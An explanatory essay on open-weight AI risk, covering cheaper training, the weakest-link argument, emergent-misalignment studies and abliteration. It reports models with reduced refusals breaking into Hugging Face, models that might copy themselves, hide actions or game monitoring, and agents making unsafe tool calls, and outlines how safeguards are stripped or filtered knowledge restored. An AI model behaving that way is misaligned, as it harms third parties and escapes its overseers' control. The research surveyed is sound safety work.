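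The runs of 2026 have also fallen behind the trend. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest run had used up to 6 × 10²³ operations, so twentyfold growth would bring the record past 10²⁵ within a year. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³, and the later runs in the table used much less. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan for a far larger run on the network used for Covenant-72B. That run could return growth to the trend if it succeeds, but carrying out such a plan is much harder than announcing it.

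Epoch AI doesn't expect pooled runs to trail far behind the frontier, because better methods and hardware will help them too. It also thinks pooled runs could produce larger open models. If so, the organisers will matter more than the hobbyists who join in. Prime Intellect's announcement, *INTELLECT-1 Release*, gives "open source AGI" as the company's eventual goal. A company that published a strong model trained this way would face the same decisions about safeguards as Alibaba or Moonshot, and hobbyists could also strip that model's safeguards.

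### Why old models get cheaper

Matching any particular model gets cheaper as training methods and chips improve. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites estimates that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, and that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing power each year. Together, these gains cut the cost of a given result by about three quarters every year.

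DeepSeek-V3 is a rough check on the first estimate. It was a better model than the original GPT-4, came out 21 months later, and took about one sixth of the computation, close to the one seventh that a threefold drop each year would predict. If the threefold rate held for four years, the computation needed to match GPT-4 would fall 81-fold, from 20,000 card-years to about 250. At the rental price used earlier, the cost would fall from $56 million to $700,000, which most individuals couldn't afford but a wealthy enthusiast or a small company could.

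If both trends continued, a training run that costs $1.4 billion today, the estimate for Grok 4, would cost about $5 million after four years and $17,000 after eight. Nobody knows whether efficiency will keep improving that quickly, and hobbyists benefit only from methods that companies publish or others rediscover. The estimates also describe pretraining, and the cost of post-training may not fall as fast.

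In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it worried about misuse, and released it that November. Small teams can now pay to train models of that size out of their own pockets, as the $200 project suggests, although size is a poor guide to a model's quality. Few people would now bother to train GPT-2 to write disinformation, because they can download a much better model.

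### Reinforcement learning on borrowed machines

Hobbyists can get more from a limited budget by improving a model that somebody else has already pretrained. One way is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a task and a program scores them. Generating the attempts often takes more than 90% of a run's time, according to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*. Home computers can do this separately and send back only the text and scores, while a data-centre card adjusts the weights. Apple's computers suit this work because they have enough memory for models that don't fit on a gaming card.

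Pooling computers suits reinforcement learning better than pretraining. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts at problems for INTELLECT-2, which started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The machines could use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they didn't have to wait for the latest weights. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that Nous Research used its own network to post-train a 36-billion-parameter base model, although the machines were in data centres. Prime Intellect went back to a conventional centralised setup for the larger INTELLECT-3, which suggests that a company with enough money still prefers one.

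Reinforcement learning needs an easy and reliable way to score attempts, so it could help most with hacking, where a program can check the results. OpenAI gained little when it tried to improve gpt-oss at hacking this way, but it used only 264 puzzles. A community that collected many thousands might do better if it kept the puzzles varied and free of shortcuts.

### AI agents as hired engineers

A lack of staff may become less of an obstacle as AI agents take over engineering work. In *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026), Prime Intellect reports that a swarm of more than 2,000 agents running on the open-weight GLM-5.3 rewrote its coding program in another programming language in two weeks. A hobbyist could in principle run a similar swarm on rented machines without any closed-model company's approval.

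The rewrite used more than 200 billion tokens. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million, that would cost $100,000, so using agents on this scale replaces salaries with computing costs. The result is also the company's claim about its own product. The agents had a working version of the program to copy and could test each piece against it. Someone training a new model has no finished version to compare with, and may learn only after weeks of computation that an early choice was wrong.

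Agents should help much more with fine-tuning. A beginner might struggle with incompatible software, badly formatted examples or a model that starts producing nonsense, and an agent can often read the error messages and fix the problem. Each attempt takes only hours, so the agent can learn from failures quickly. Hobbyists who couldn't have fine-tuned a model two years ago can probably do it now with an agent's help. The agent could also write training exercises and check the answers that a computer can verify.

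But an agent can't supply 20,000 card-years of computing or a laboratory's private notes. It makes the engineering easier, but engineering was never the main obstacle to a hobbyist training a frontier model. Agents could matter more indirectly if they speed up the discovery of better training methods, which would make every later run cheaper.

### When yesterday's dangerous model becomes cheap

Suppose that some future model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and that its developer keeps it closed. On current trends, the cost of training an equally capable model falls about fourfold each year, so after some years a small group could afford to train one. Keeping the original closed would then have given only temporary protection. This argument holds even if hobbyists never catch up with the frontier, as long as the danger stays the same while the price falls.

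Defenders also gain from that time. By the time a small group could train a model as good at hacking as today's best, software companies would have had years to use stronger models to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. This argument is fairly strong for widely used software that updates itself, but weaker for a hospital with old machines that nobody patches. Biology has no equivalent of automatic updates, so the delay helps there only if governments and companies use it to fund better defences, such as vaccines and checks on DNA orders.

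Hobbyists don't need to train a dangerous model themselves as long as developers keep publishing strong weights, because downloading a model is cheaper. This is why people who want an uncensored model don't join pooled training runs. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 got a model that was months behind the best closed models, while the best pooled run had only just matched Llama 2. Developers' releases therefore largely determine what hobbyists can do, and training from scratch adds almost nothing.

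The reply is weaker if published models lack the dangerous knowledge, as they would if every developer of strong open-weight models filtered its pretraining data well. Even then, the cheapest route for a would-be weapon maker would probably be to put the knowledge back into a filtered model. By the same arithmetic as before, the longest attack in O'Brien and colleagues' tests of filtering would take about four days on one gaming card, or cost about $35 in rented computing. The right documents would cost far more, but training from scratch would require the same documents and vastly more computation.

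Developers might also stop publishing their best weights, because of new laws or for commercial reasons. People would keep the copies they already had, so training from scratch would matter only for abilities beyond those of the last models released. To gain those abilities, hobbyists would have to outdo companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, with fewer published methods to learn from. Rising efficiency could eventually make the computing affordable for a small group, but that would be slow, and the group would still need expertise and data.

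## Does the least careful user set the level of risk

Most people who download an uncensored model will never hurt anyone with it. The weakest-link argument offers a reason to worry anyway:

1. Some catastrophes, such as the release of an engineered virus, need only one careless or malicious actor.
2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, many people hold them and nobody can take them back.
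3. Among so many people, at least one is likely to be careless or malicious enough.
4. The least careful holder therefore sets the level of risk, however careful everyone else is.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the model can give the least careful user help that makes a difference. If it can't, the number of people who hold the weights doesn't matter.

### The weakest-link rule in economics

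A public good benefits everyone in a community, whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had traditionally assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described alternatives, including a weakest-link rule, under which everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. In a short correction to that paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) writes the rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the amount everyone gets. For example, if each household maintains its own stretch of the dyke around a low-lying town, the lowest stretch determines how well the whole town is protected.

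Hirshleifer reached the fairly hopeful conclusion that people shirk less under this rule than when contributions simply add up, because any one of them can spoil the result for all, including themselves. This works for the dyke because every household wants to stay dry, but it doesn't work for someone who downloads a model to cause harm.

Many harms from AI add up across users instead of following the weakest-link rule. A thousand ordinary offenders making scam letters or fake nude pictures do more damage than the single worst one. Some defences follow what Hirshleifer called the best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. One researcher who finds a software flaw and publishes a fix protects everybody who installs it, and wide access to a good model makes it more likely that somebody will find the flaw and fix it.

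The argument fits harms that one person could cause and nobody could easily stop, and AI policy writing often uses it without naming it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They point out that publishing weights exposes a model to every kind of user at once, from beginners to well-funded teams, and that the developer cannot choose who gets access. A beginner can also run a model that a professional has stripped of its safeguards.

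### What happens when every variant shares a base model

If each of n holders has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If there are 10,000 variants of a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

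The formula's total risk approaches certainty as the number of variants grows because it assumes that each variant's chance is independent of the others'. But variants of one base model have nearly everything in common. If the base model lacks the knowledge to help with a virus, abliterating it 10,000 times won't add that knowledge.

Suppose instead that the base model has a 1% chance of being capable of the harm, and that if it is, each variant has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing it. Any single variant still has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the harm (1% of one in 10,000). But the total for 10,000 variants is now about 0.6%, because the chance of a catastrophe is 63% if the base model is capable and zero if it isn't.

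| Variants (all figures invented) | Total risk if variants are independent | Total risk if they share a base model | Risk if that base model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1.0% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.0% | Almost 100% |

When variants share a base model, the total risk never goes above 1%, no matter how many variants people make. The developer sets that limit by deciding what to train and whether to publish it. Hobbyists can raise the limit a little by training on specialist data or connecting the model to better tools, but mostly they bring the risk closer to it.

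A developer who publishes a capable model by mistake is in the last column, where the number of copies matters a great deal and nobody can undo the release. Deleting uploads could still help, because cutting 10,000 variants to 1,000 would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 63% to about 10%. But hubs have found it hard to remove even a few models permanently.

The number of variants is also a poor measure of the number of chances for harm. 10a Labs counted about 11,600 uncensored originals and compressed copies, but one popular file may have thousands of users while many others have none. Nearly everyone who has a file would never try to cause harm with it. The few who would try need skill and materials, and most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed at the core tasks even with AI. The least careful user is therefore dangerous only if he is also reasonably competent or very lucky.

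The formula also doesn't account for how people react to near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify that their AI systems are safe, uses the same formula to estimate the chance that at least one of many AI systems causes a disaster, and rejects it as naive. If a developer catches one of its systems making a competent attempt at something catastrophic, the developer can switch off all the similar ones, so later attempts become less likely. This effect is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer can't switch off other people's copies. Police, hospitals and companies that sell DNA could still respond to a failed attack, though probably more slowly.

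### The weakest link among developers

A base model limits what all its variants can do, but there are several strong base models. If ten developers each published one, and each model had an independent 1% chance of being capable of the harm, the chance that at least one was capable would be nearly 10%. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, since developers use similar methods and data, but the combined chance would still be higher than for one model.

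The weakest-link argument is therefore more convincing for developers than for hobbyists. Few companies can train a strong model, and any one of them can make more capability available to everyone by publishing the weights. Suppose one company spends heavily on filtering biology out of its training data, and a month later a rival publishes an equally strong model trained on unfiltered data. Anyone who wants the dangerous knowledge will download the rival's model, so under the weakest-link rule, the first company's extra effort is wasted.

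Developers have less reason to work on safety than Hirshleifer's households had to maintain their stretch of the dyke, because the households' own homes were at stake. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, describes a collective-action problem: a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society at large. A shared rule would help more than restraint by a single company, provided it also covered the company most tempted to ignore it.

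### Misuse and loss of control

Removing refusals makes misuse easier, where a person wants the harm and the model helps. The effect is less obvious for loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the person running it, for example by copying itself to another machine or hiding what it has done. An uncensored model refuses its user less often, so in one sense it is more obedient. But it may also be more likely to do something harmful that its user never asked for, such as breaking into another system because that is the quickest way to finish a task.

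In July 2026, models whose refusals OpenAI had reduced for a test broke into Hugging Face. The reduction may help explain why the models didn't refuse to attack, but not why they attacked a real company. They were closed models run by their own developer, so the case shows that loss of control can happen without hobbyists.

The formula also applies to loss of control, where the weak link could be someone with no bad intentions who gives an agent his passwords and leaves it running overnight. There are probably far more people like that than would-be poisoners. But an agent would need to be very capable to cause a catastrophe by itself, and the models that fit on home computers are well behind the best ones.

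Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping them closed. They would add it if such evidence appeared. Z.ai publishes its models' weights and has an interest in keeping the list short, but the reading of the evidence seems fair. Their list of accidents suggests one way publishing weights could make loss of control worse. When many applications depend on a few base models, a flaw in one of them, such as an ability to game monitoring, spreads to every model built on it, and the developer can't correct it in copies that people already have.

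### Narrow training that spreads

One reason to suspect that removing refusals has wider effects is that, in some experiments, training on a narrow task changed a model's behavior in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

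Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and personal finance. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly.

Hobbyists who fine-tune a model to comply with harmful requests also train it on one kind of bad behavior, so the behavior might spread in the same way. The resemblance isn't close, though, because the model in the experiments learned to give its users answers that would hurt them, while a hobbyist's examples teach it to give users what they ask for.

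The OpenAI team also tested what they call "helpful-only" models, which had never learned to refuse. They made a version of GPT-4o by leaving refusals out of its post-training and rewarding it for answering every request. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas such as replies to a vulnerable user, and showed no general malice. A model can evidently lack refusals without becoming broadly hostile.

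When the team fine-tuned the helpful-only model on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one did. But when the team used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, another OpenAI model, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the version with safety training. A model without refusals may therefore be easier to misalign in later training, which would matter because hobbyists often build on each other's models. However, OpenAI's helpful-only models never learned to refuse, and a model that has lost its refusals could behave differently.

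In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 sets of examples already known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested them on about 3,200 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out prompts on the subject each model was trained on, so a model trained on bad medical advice didn't score worse just for giving more of it.

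The score is the rise in a model's misbehavior after training, as a share of the largest rise possible. If a model misbehaved in 20% of answers before training and 60% afterwards, the rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 points, so the model scores 0.5. Mistral's Ministral 3 14B scored 0.57 on average and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.31, while Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.08 and Qwen 3.8 27B almost zero. Size made no clear difference. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect general damage to the model rather than malicious behavior, because it also lost almost seven points on ordinary tests of ability.

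The near-zero result for Qwen 3.8 may understate the risk. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may not have reached much of the model, because most of its layers have an unusual design that the method left partly untouched. A hobbyist who retrained all the weights might get a different result. The team also trained each model only once on each set of examples, so another run might differ.

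Two of their findings matter for hobbyists. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the spread of misbehavior. And each model's average refusal rate changed by no more than about six percentage points, even in the models that misbehaved much more. Together with the results from OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o, this suggests that spreading misbehavior and missing refusals are largely separate problems.

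The effect may also be less robust than the early papers implied. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 good examples were enough to undo the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao and colleagues saw an apparent recovery that was similarly rapid, but it largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. A few good examples therefore can't be counted on to repair a badly behaved model.

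### Uncensored models as agents

Abliteration uses no training examples, so misbehavior can't spread from them, but it could still have side effects. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, the independent researcher Fafuła (2026) looked for side effects in abliterated models that anyone can download. Fafuła compared the original and abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model. All four received the same research notes on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and bet on whether each share would rise or fall, making 21,600 decisions in total.

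The original models never refused the task, so abliteration had no refusals to remove. Even so, the abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words expressing doubt when they had to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and clearly rose for Qwen. None of the four versions had any skill at picking shares.

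The study is a draft by one person, covering one task and two pairs of models. A tendency to bet on rising shares is also very different from rebellion. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that abliteration only removes refusals. A user who lets such a model make financial decisions could lose money because of this tendency. Fafuła also had to discard one set of results because an outdated file in the abliterated Gemma's download had garbled the model's instructions. Most people who download an uncensored model wouldn't notice a fault like that, and it could affect an agent as much as the missing refusals do.

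*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how five open-weight models handled harmful requests in plain chat and when they had tools for jobs such as transferring money, changing students' grades and retrieving patients' records. The models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat, but with tools they made an unsafe call in 10% to 52% of the cases they had refused. Refusals thus give less protection in an agent than in a chatbot, so hobbyists have less protection to remove from an agent.

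The researchers then suppressed the refusal signal. In Cohere's Command R 7B, refusals in chat fell from 68% to 33%, and the share of harmful prompts that led to unsafe calls rose from 12% to 18%. Mistral 7B's share rose from 32.5% to 35%, which is within the margin of error. The edit didn't reduce refusals in the Qwen and Gemma models, so we can't learn from them what successful abliteration does to an agent. The user asked for the harm every time, so the experiment tested misuse.

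None of these studies tested an uncensored model in a situation where it could resist shutdown or gather resources for itself, so they don't show whether removing refusals makes loss of control more likely. For now, the case for worrying about hobbyists is based on misuse.

### Whether to release the weights

If developers set the maximum risk, the most important decision is whether to publish a strong model's weights. Some people would hold back any model above a certain level of dangerous capability. Tse and colleagues think this level should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's developer can monitor accounts and block users. They want developers to judge a model by the most a well-funded attacker could get out of it after further training. They would suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line" and release riskier models in stages.

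The strongest reason for this position is that a developer can always release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then through its own servers, and as downloadable weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This gave some defenders a head start and let Z.ai change its mind at any point before it published the weights. Abliteration.ai was still selling a version without refusals by September.

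Deciding where the level should be is the hard part. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet set thresholds for open-weight models, and they recommend an overall judgement instead of a number, based on how people will use the model, who could misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer with a launch date to meet would be judging its own product.

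Other people put more weight on the benefits of publishing model weights and on the danger of leaving powerful models in a few hands. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's release let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model, and that wide access spreads power as well as risk. Heretic's developer also made the argument about power. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims, and that communities can adapt a model to languages the big companies neglect. They also cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

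Supporters of open weights also have an answer to the weakest-link argument. If nobody publishes weights, the strongest models belong to a handful of companies and the governments that can put pressure on them. Far fewer actors could then misuse the models, but each would be far more powerful, and outsiders couldn't inspect them. One reckless company could do more damage than a reckless hobbyist. This answer is weaker against the proposal to hold back only the most dangerous models, because most of the benefits of open weights would remain. A school or a small business seldom needs a model that can help design a virus. The two sides disagree mainly about the strongest releases, and about how much would be lost by delaying them a year or two.

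A third group wants evidence that publishing a model adds to the risk before anyone restricts it. Casper and colleagues, citing Kapoor and colleagues (2024), write that it is still unclear how much extra risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk, which compares a release with the alternatives people already have. On this view, the possibility that some careless person could misuse a model isn't enough reason to restrict it.

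The demand for evidence is reasonable because it protects useful models from restrictions based on guesswork. But small increases can add up over a series of releases, as OpenAI's researchers warned after testing gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Comparing each new model with what people could do at a fixed date, say two years earlier, would reveal a rise that month-to-month comparisons miss.

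Because developers can't see how people use downloaded models, a lack of reported disasters is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Tests before release provide better evidence, while the developer can still act on a bad result, but Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare new models with the tools people already have. A developer could make this comparison by removing a model's refusals itself and measuring how much more people achieve with it than with the best model already available for download.
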